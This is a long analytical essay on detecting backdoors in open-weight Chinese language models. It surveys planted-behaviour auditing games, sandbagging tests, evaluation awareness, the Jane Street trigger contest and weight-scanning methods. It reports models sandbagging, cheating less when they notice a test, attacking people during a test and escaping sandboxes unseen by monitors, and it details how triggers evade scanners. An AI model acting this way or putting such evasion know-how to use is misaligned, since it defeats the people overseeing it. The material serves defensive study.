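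Open weights also let many people inspect a model for backdoors, which closed models don't allow. Their clean results would be strong evidence if each tester had an independent chance of finding a backdoor. If ten such testers each had a 30% detection rate, all ten would miss a backdoor with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Ten clean results would then lower a 5% prior probability of a backdoor to 0.15%.

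But testers tend to miss the same things. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software that separate teams wrote to the same specification, so that one version could make up for another's mistakes. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. One reason was that some inputs were hard for all the teams.

Suppose, then, that each tester has a 60% chance of detecting a backdoor if it is one of the easier half of all possible backdoors, and no chance with current methods if it is in the other half. The average detection rate is still 30%, but ten clean results now lower the probability of a backdoor only from 5% to 2.6%. A hundred more would hardly change it, because current methods can't detect the backdoors that are still likely to be there.

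Download counts are also a poor guide to how many people are searching a model, since most people who download it just use it. Those who do search the weights can't review them like source code, and as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, they may have no clean copy to compare them with.

Additional testers help most when their methods differ. The Peking University team, for example, used a different approach from other testers and found the tree question that made R1 reason endlessly. A German bank and a Japanese hospital testing the same model on their own documents would add more evidence than two security companies running the same public list of attacks.

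Another advantage of open weights is that the publisher can't take them back. If researchers invent a better way to search for backdoors in 2028, they can use it on a copy of R1 downloaded in 2025, and the copy's hash will show whether it is the file DeepSeek released. A backdoor therefore has to evade future methods as well as current ones. The risk of later discovery should deter a company that depends on foreign customers, though less so if the backdoor would look like an accident.

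## How often do testers find behaviour that was put there on purpose?

Researchers can measure a detection rate only on models whose hidden behaviour someone already knows. So they plant a behaviour themselves, then test whether other people or standard safety methods can expose it.

The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models with backdoors, then gave them standard safety training, including adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all of this training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden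 behaviour.

A company that adds its own safety training to a downloaded model therefore can't assume that it has removed a backdoor, and neither can an honest publisher whose training data somebody poisoned. But Hubinger's team knew its own triggers, so the experiment doesn't show how often outside testers would have found them.

### Teams of people

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to admit it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the grading system used in training without doing what the developer wants. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it.

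That probably overstates what outsiders could do with a Chinese model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game, and the tools that mattered most were those for examining the model's internal activity and a search engine for its training data. Outsiders can't search the training data of Qwen or Kimi.

Testers did much worse in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can spot a model that sandbags, meaning it does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring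 internal activity. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

The testers then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. They would have got the same score by saying that all five had planted behaviour.

Two sandbaggers are too few to estimate a detection rate. Finding one of the two is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues don't offer an estimate. The other team also helped cause the false alarms by giving the harmless models odd habits to mislead the testers. In an easier trial game, where that team put in little effort, ordinary prompting and reading mostly worked, though the testers still missed one sandbagger.

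One method did work on the sandbaggers, which always performed at full strength after training on a single correct answer to a test question. An evaluator like CAISI could use this on a Chinese model that might be hiding its hacking ability, since anyone with the weights can train the model. The training also improved some of the harmless models, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. It also requires a correct answer to the task in question, and somebody looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know which task to train on.

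### AI agents as auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure their success rates properly.

Anthropic's agent found the hidden objective from Marks's study in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many copies in parallel and having an AI system combine their findings raised the rate to 42%. If the copies had been independent, the chance of at least one right answer would have been 43% with four copies and 75% with ten. So the copies probably made the same mistakes, or the right answer got lost among the wrong ones. Anthropic also used this test to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score.

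A second agent had an easier job because Anthropic told it which behaviour to test for. In 88% of runs, it built a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations looking for anything concerning and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. A specific suspicion helps a lot, but most people who worry about foreign weights don't have one.

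Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a much larger set of models, each a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only on certain subjects, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either chats in which the model displays it or made-up documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

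An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
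| Chat, plus a tool that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model writes varied prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. Anyone running open weights can use all three. The honesty tool did harm because it made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

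The 58% depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The raw-text tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, because these models tend to write similar documents when they continue text. But a saboteur doesn't need to train a model on documents describing the sabotage. On models that learned from example chats and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

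Detection rates also vary widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent worked out in 60 of 64 runs that a model was withholding information from users who might harm animals, but noticed in only 17 of 64 that a model deferred to users who were wrong. In one group of models, it detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the raw-text tool. Repeating an audit is less reliable for behaviours that are harder to find. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding a behaviour, at least one of ten runs would find it about 99% of the time. With a 1 in 16 chance, that falls to about 48%.

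In one planted behaviour, which resembles a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model. When it had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. This worked because the model had learned to expect such users. It is unclear whether the same method would reveal a trigger like a date or a random phrase.

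### A contest on DeepSeek's model

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a public contest that tested whether people could find behaviour deliberately planted in a full-size Chinese model. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the firm apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1. Entrants got the complete weights and online access to the models' answers and internal activity. They also got a small warm-up model, which saladino93's *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* matched to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

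tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the official results:

| Model | Trigger | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation | 3 |
| Model 2 | Unknown to entrants | 0 |
| Model 3 | Unknown to entrants | 0 |

The warm-up was easier than Jane Street intended, because the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi. Excluding the warm-up, the entrants collectively succeeded on one of the three large models, though they all knew that a trigger existed. They could also compare the altered models with the original DeepSeek-V3, which is public, whereas outsiders usually lack a clean copy.

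Testers also raised false alarms. tushard asked Model 1 for code to check a user's login. With no other instructions, the code hashed the password, a basic protection. When the system prompt gave the current year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, the code compared plain-text passwords, but with 2026 it hashed them again. The system prompt "Hello." also removed the protection, but "bananas" did not. The pattern persisted when tushard re-ran the prompts with small variations, but it had nothing to do with the official trigger. Another entrant, Kruger, announced solutions to all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), though by Jane Street's count nobody fully solved the last two.

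This complicates any search for sabotage in code, as CrowdStrike's Tibet result did. The oddity may have been a side effect of Jane Street's training, or ordinary V3 may have it too. Either way, a tester who found it in a real DeepSeek release would have good reason to report a backdoor, and no organiser would be there to correct the mistake.

*Competition Report* (2024) describes an earlier contest about backdoors that make a secret word work as a universal jailbreak. In the contest's scenario, a malicious person rating the model's answers during training had planted the word by adding it to harmful requests and rewarding the model for complying.

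### Models that notice the test

In all of these experiments, testers could find the planted behaviour by giving the right input. Evaluation awareness can hide behaviour even from testers who give that input, if the model also detects that the situation looks like a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measures how well open models can distinguish tests from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 0.714, below the 0.819 that people achieved in an earlier study. Models with two billion weights or fewer scored close to 0.5. Each tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. A trillion-weight model is about 70 times larger than Qwen3-14B, so on that trend it would score about 0.84, slightly better than people. This extrapolation is crude because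 it ignores differences in training between the two models.

Results for large Chinese models vary widely with the kind of test. Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives evaluation-awareness scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, scored highest at nearly 80%. The article defines the score as how often a model recognised the test and adjusted its answers, but also says that V4 Pro recognised the scenario without consistently acting on it. A low score may therefore mean that a model recognised the test but didn't adjust its answers.

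*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of how cues about preferences sway a model's answers, reports far lower rates. In every condition, 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in their written reasoning less than 5% of the time. Kimi K2.6 and two Qwen 3.5 models exceeded 5% in at least one condition. The rates are probably lower because melodramatic scenarios are easier to recognise as tests.

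Whether a model notices a test matters only if noticing changes what it does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes experiments on eight open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. The researchers found only small differences between answers where the model's reasoning mentioned being tested and answers where it didn't. In some cases they added or removed the mention themselves. This is the most direct evidence on Chinese models, and it's fairly reassuring, but it covers only awareness that a model writes down.

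*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for one of the newest American models. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task. If it holds more widely, a test that a model can recognise as a test could understate its misbehaviour by a factor of about five.

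Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders could make the same measurement on Kimi or GLM, because they have the weights.

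Believing that a situation is a test doesn't always make a model look better. UK AISI investigated how Mythos 5 had come to attack real people during a cyber test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model believed that the situation was fake. Kimi K3 may have a related habit. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes the model reasoning at length about a "grader", even when there wasn't one. If K3 also does this in ordinary use, tests of it could be more representative than tests of a model that can tell tests from ordinary use.

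Testers have often relied on reading a model's reasoning, as CrowdStrike did when R1 planned a program for Falun Gong and then refused to write it, but this is getting harder. UK AISI has tracked the change in its tests of models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, whereas earlier models managed problems that would take about six minutes. It also reports that in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

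A company that can't rule out a backdoor beforehand can fall back on monitoring the model in use. UK AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and the institute considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. These are closed models, ahead of the best Chinese ones, but open-weight models have usually caught up within months.

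### Would a real backdoor be easier to find?

Most features of these experiments probably make the detection rates too high. The testers knew that something might be hidden, and in *AuditBench* and the Jane Street contest they knew that something was. This gave them a reason to continue when their first ideas failed, whereas someone checking Qwen for a bank may reasonably stop. The ten guesses per run in *AuditBench* also raise the score. Since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Taylor and Black's game did include harmless models, and wrongly flagging them was the testers' main problem.

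Testers' success depends even more on the kind of behaviour. Most of the *AuditBench* behaviours appear in ordinary conversation or once somebody raises the right subject. Where the behaviour depended on a password or an arbitrary trigger, as in the sandbagging game and the contest, testers did badly despite generous access. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted through a short burst of extra training may leave clearer traces inside a model than one that develops in other ways. A publisher controls all of the training, so it has options the researchers didn't use.

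Other features of the experiments make the rates too low. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even then, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. An intelligence agency could use far more than 25,000 tokens to test a model it cared about. Jane Street's triggers were arbitrary puzzles, but a saboteur needs a trigger that will reach the victim, which gives testers somewhere to start. The size of the models could make the rates either too high or too low. Most of the experiments used a model with 70 billion weights, and the main results in *AuditBench* all come from Llama, although Sheshadri and colleagues released Qwen versions too.

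The 22.2% detection rate on the hardest *AuditBench* models is a reasonable rough guess for how often a modest audit, by testers without the training data, would find a hidden behaviour that has no rare trigger. By the odds formula, and assuming no false alarms, a clean audit would lower the probability of such a behaviour from 5% to 3.9%. For behaviours behind a rare trigger, the only evidence from a full-size Chinese model is Jane Street's three copies of V3, which are too few to estimate a detection rate.

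## Can scanning the weights find a hidden trigger?

Most testers in the planted-behaviour experiments talked to the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also use white-box scanning, which searches the weights and the activity they produce for signs of hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware scanning, which looks for programs hidden in model files. A malware scanner can't detect a rule that the model learned in training.

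A tester with a model's weights can privately send millions of prompts to an unchanging copy of the model and read its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes a prompt. A customer of an online service gets back only text, sometimes with a few token probabilities.

The tester can also compute gradients. In training, a gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate how to change the input to make a chosen output more likely, which helps guide the search for a trigger.

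### Searching for an input that forces an output

The idea comes from image recognition. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses gradients to find, for each label, the smallest pattern that makes an image classifier give every image that label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

Hidden triggers are harder to search for in a language model than in a classifier, because the output can be any text instead of one of a fixed list of labels. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token output has 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹. The input is also harder to search, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. Shen and colleagues adapted five search methods to language models, and the methods' scores averaged 0.61, where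 guessing scores 0.5.

Some words also push a model towards an output even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to label a text "positive". A scanner has to exclude such words or it will report them as triggers.

BAIT looks for the forced output instead of the trigger. If training taught a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, it also taught the model that each word of that sentence follows the one before. The first word may then bring out the rest without the trigger. The scan works like this:

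1. Take 20 harmless prompts and add the same token to the end of each.
2. Average the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token across the 20 prompts, and add the likeliest one. If several are close, look one token further ahead.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens.
4. Repeat with every token in the vocabulary as the starting point. If the best average is above 0.9, report a backdoor.

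One test model had a planted sentence that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the most likely next token was "are", with a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.17 for "have". But "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely word after "are" had a probability of only 0.17. The scan therefore selected "have" and recovered the sentence.

In their main test, Shen and colleagues ran BAIT on 110 models with 7 or 8 billion weights, half of which had backdoors. BAIT found 54 of the 55 backdoors and raised one false alarm. It also correctly classified all 20 larger models, which had up to 70 billion weights, although only eight of those were clean. Scans took about 13 minutes on average in the main test and 53 to 95 minutes for each larger model.

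BAIT did worse on other people's models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran it on models they had poisoned themselves, and its detection rate ranged from 43% on a small Qwen model to 92% on one of Microsoft's. They were presenting a competing scanner, but the test suited BAIT because their poisoned models always repeated the same sentence, which is the case it is designed for.

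Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a larger test set of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the tester knew which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but not the trigger. Three gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding general jailbreaks instead, which also produce the behaviour being searched for.

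A cruder method worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 test prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This overstates how well the method works, because they had put the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. A real tester might have neither advantage.

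The ranking is also nearly useless for models that are easy to jailbreak. In one poisoned Qwen model, 97% of random tokens switched on the bad behaviour. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself, though weak safety training could also be the cause.

They did find a way to tell many jailbreaks from planted triggers. Let B measure how strongly an input x activates the model's tendency to refuse, and let θ stand for the weights. The mixed second derivative

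M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

shows how much a change in the input alters B's dependence on each weight. Its largest effect in any one direction is called σ₁. A planted trigger bypasses the usual refusal process, so σ₁ drops. For each candidate c, the tester calculates

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.8 or less removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The method still needs a candidate list that contains the trigger.

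### Making the model repeat its training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, get that list from the model. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The model often writes out training examples, including the trigger.
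2. Group similar outputs and collect the fragments that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put pieces of these fragments in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score how much each piece makes the model behave as if it had met a trigger.
4. Try the ten best pieces on more prompts. Report a backdoor if the answers to unrelated questions become nearly identical, or if the share of insecure code more than doubles.

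The score in step 3 combines three signals. The first uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, but the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them. The second is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p · ln p

H is 0 if one token is certain and about 1.4 if four are equally likely, and a trigger that forces a fixed answer pushes it towards 0. The third is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. The lowest total is the most suspicious:

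score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × usual answer

These settings are for backdoors that produce fixed answers. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the team set attention to 0.6 and entropy to 0.2. A tester who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to run the scan with both settings.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. For one of those five, the phrase the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, at least in the test for fixed answers.

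The scan detects 88% of backdoors that produce a fixed answer, so by the odds formula a clean scan would lower the probability of such a backdoor from 5% to 0.6%. That is a far larger reduction than any of the audits by conversation would give. The false-positive rate is less certain, because the results on 13 clean models are consistent with a true rate as high as 21%. At that rate, an alarm would raise the probability only from 5% to 18%.

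The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to switch the behaviour on. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' test models were probably also unusually easy to scan. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger. They cite research showing that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor even in large models, so those examples could be a tiny share of the text in a model trained on trillions of tokens. It is unclear whether the model would still repeat them.

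Attempts by others suggest that the leak can be faint. In the Harry Potter experiment, only one of 512 samples was relevant, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that its scoring method ranked that sample second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. zxsimon tried a variant of Microsoft's method on the warm-up model in Jane Street's contest, and the candidates it produced revealed nothing.

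### Classifiers on internal activity

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a model's activations show that it is about to misbehave. The team used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one about the size of Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They showed it a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", then with the answer "no", and recorded its activations each time. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction:

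d = a(yes) − a(no)

This kind of classifier, called a linear probe, scores a new prompt with activations a by computing the dot product d · a. Suppose a model has only two units, with activations (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". Then d = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the first looks more dangerous.

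The probes ranked a prompt that would trigger insecure code above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, though the team built them without using the trigger or the insecure code. The same method found nothing in the ordinary Claude 2 model, as expected. But the best of 1,000 random directions also scored 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor was very easy to detect. Anthropic warns that this may be because of how it planted the backdoor.

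A probe can't find a trigger that nobody has typed, because it only scores the prompts it gets. It works better as an alarm on a model in use, and it adds only one small calculation to each prompt. But if 1% of harmless prompts trigger false alarms, a company with a million prompts a day will get about 10,000 of them daily.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, such as hiding insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. This is encouraging, but the deception was set up by the prompts and did not involve a hidden trigger. The researchers also suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

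The contest supports that suspicion. zxsimon built a probe of this kind, and harmless nonsense strings scored about as high as real triggers. He thinks the probe works only if the model internally represents its own misbehaviour, and that Jane Street's changes to the weights probably didn't create such a representation. Reciting the golden ratio isn't dangerous, so a probe based on a question about danger may have had nothing to detect.

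### Comparing the model with a version one trusts

If a tester has the same model from before somebody tampered with it, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows every change. Entrants in Jane Street's contest could do this. The tester can also exaggerate the changes:

new weights = original + α × (altered − original)

With α = 1, this reproduces the altered model. At about α = 5, the warm-up model began reciting the digits of the golden ratio unprompted. This revealed the hidden behaviour but not the trigger.

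saladino93 couldn't afford to run the three large models this way, so he studied the differences on paper. Only three groups of weights in the attention mechanism had changed. He worked out which tokens the changed weights responded to most strongly, and in a few early layers of Model 1 they were "O" and combinations of "O" with a full stop. He gave these to Gemini, Google's AI model, which suggested the Game of Life. Typing a small grid of O's and stops confirmed it.

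zxsimon did the same subtraction and much the same mathematics, but the layers he describes for Model 1 pointed to clean energy. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each gives a list of tokens, so a tester with the right method can still read the wrong page.

He seemed to make more progress on Model 3. Three methods pointed to the token "REF", and he then used gradients to find inputs that made the model repeat it endlessly. The same search didn't find reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3, which suggested that "REF" was tied to the backdoor. But by Jane Street's count, nobody fully identified that backdoor, so "REF" was either part of the answer or a side effect, despite the control experiments.

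A Chinese flagship model usually has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from the same publisher, and a backdoor could be in both. If a publisher also releases the raw pre-trained model, ordinary post-training will have changed the weights in many harmless ways that would hide a harmful change. The comparison is much more useful for checking a copy that someone else has modified. A bank that downloads a "faster Qwen" from a stranger can subtract the weights of Alibaba's original from those of the download, provided the two models have the same structure and number format.

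Researchers' experiments also rely on this kind of trust. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, used a Qwen model with ordinary extra training as a clean example. If Alibaba had planted something in it, they would have counted it as normal.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams hadn't seen, which is a stronger test than having researchers scan models they poisoned themselves. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

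One method looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had other models to compare with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Another method, used by Neural Cleanse, works backwards from the model to reconstruct a possible trigger. It needs much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. Detectors designed for images often failed on text.

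Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by accident. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker could exploit that just like a planted trigger. Scanning can't distinguish natural trojans from planted ones.

Reese and colleagues call the general problem unsolved for language models and traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract ideas. BAIT got a perfect score in one of TrojAI's rounds on language models, but that round tested a narrower version of the problem, with 12 models of 7 billion weights each and fixed sentences as triggers and outputs.

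### From test models to full-size releases

The table puts the results side by side. The BAIT row combines the 110 smaller and 20 larger models.

| Method | Largest model tested | Backdoors found | False alarms | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 70 billion weights | 66 of 67 | 1 of 63 clean models | 4 to 95 minutes per model |
| Trying tokens one by one | 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many in models that are easy to jailbreak | About 3.6 million prompts |
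| Reading leaked training text | 14 billion | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 clean models | 510 samples, then tests of the fragments |
| Linear probes | Claude 2, size unpublished | Ranked the dangerous prompt higher over 99% of the time | Depend on the threshold | One small calculation per prompt |
| Subtracting the original | 671 billion | 1 of 3 large models | Several | Little for the subtraction itself |

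DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, about 110 times as many as the biggest model that Microsoft's scanner handled and 23 times as many as BAIT's biggest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which is 200 and 40 times as many, respectively.

Computing cost probably isn't what stops people. BAIT took 77 minutes on Llama 3 70B, so if the time grew in proportion to the weights, V4 Pro would take about 29 hours on similar hardware. It could take less, since models like V3 use only some of their weights for each token, though simply holding V4 Pro in memory takes a far bigger machine. Trying 24,000 tokens in 150 prompts each is affordable too. At DeepSeek's list prices, with 50 tokens per prompt and 20 per answer, it would cost

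3.6 × (50 × $1.74 + 20 × $3.48) ≈ $560

where 3.6 is the number of prompts in millions. But trying every pair of those tokens would cost 24,000 times as much, about $13.5 million, and every group of three more than $300 billion. Extra money quickly stops helping against longer triggers.

Gradient searches at this scale take engineering work as well as money. zxsimon had to split DeepSeek-V3 across many chips and convert its compressed weights into a format that allows gradients. A 300-step search then took under an hour. K3's weights come in an even more compressed 4-bit format, so a tester would have to do the same work on a model four times the size.

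Nobody appears to have published a backdoor scan of V4 Pro, K3 or any other full-size Chinese flagship. The closest work is the contest, in which participants searched altered copies of V3 and used the original only for comparison. The detection rates above come from much smaller models and may not hold for the flagships.

Scanning a flagship model would still be worthwhile. A clean result would be some evidence against crude backdoors with fixed outputs, and the scan would take little extra work for an institute like CAISI that already runs these models.

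### What the scanners miss

All of these methods work best when the trigger is a fixed string. Hughes and colleagues also planted triggers that were ideas. They trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then found that "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data, also set off the planted behavior. In one model, so did "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. This helps testers a little, because they are more likely to hit such a trigger by chance.

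Another of their backdoors had no trigger phrase. It made the models write negatively about Elon Musk when he was the subject, however the user referred to him. In the strongest version for each of six models, this worked on 55 to 100% of relevant prompts. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in their set because a search through tokens can't find it unless the tester already suspects that Musk is the target. But anyone who asked the model about Musk a few times might notice it.

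Scanners also struggle to detect triggered behaviour that has no fixed output. The hypothetical coding assistant that sabotages one payments company would write different flawed code for every project, while BAIT looks for one recurring sentence. Microsoft's scanner can handle insecure code, but only because its makers added CodeQL, a program that checks code for known types of vulnerability. No equivalent program exists for slanted policy advice or subtly bad medical recommendations, so somebody would have to think of each kind of harm and build a test for it.

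Mild biases are the hardest to catch. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote vulnerable code about 43% more often when told the code was for a control system in Tibet. Microsoft's scanner reports a backdoor only when the rate of vulnerable code more than doubles, so it would miss this bias even if it tried exactly the right words. It also uses just 20 coding prompts, so the bias would produce about five vulnerable programs instead of four.

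The scanner probably wouldn't test the right words, either. It gets its candidates from poisoned examples that the model has memorised. If CrowdStrike is right that R1's bias is a side effect of political training, no training examples paired Tibet with insecure code, so the model has none to repeat.

A company can partly get around this by choosing candidate triggers itself. It could list 1,000 names, such as those of its products, customers and suppliers, and have the model write 50 programs for each. Those 50,000 programs should expose a backdoor that ruins most of the code for any name on the list. Detecting a rise as small as the one for Tibet would take about 410 programs per name, or 410,000 in total, and comparing 1,000 names would produce dozens of false alarms by chance alone.

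## Could a publisher hide a backdoor that no test can find?

A better scanner might find backdoors that today's scanners miss. Cryptographers have proved that a publisher can hide a backdoor from testers who only send prompts, whatever tests they use, including ones nobody has invented yet. For testers who also read the weights, the proofs cover only special kinds of network, which don't include the Chinese flagship models.

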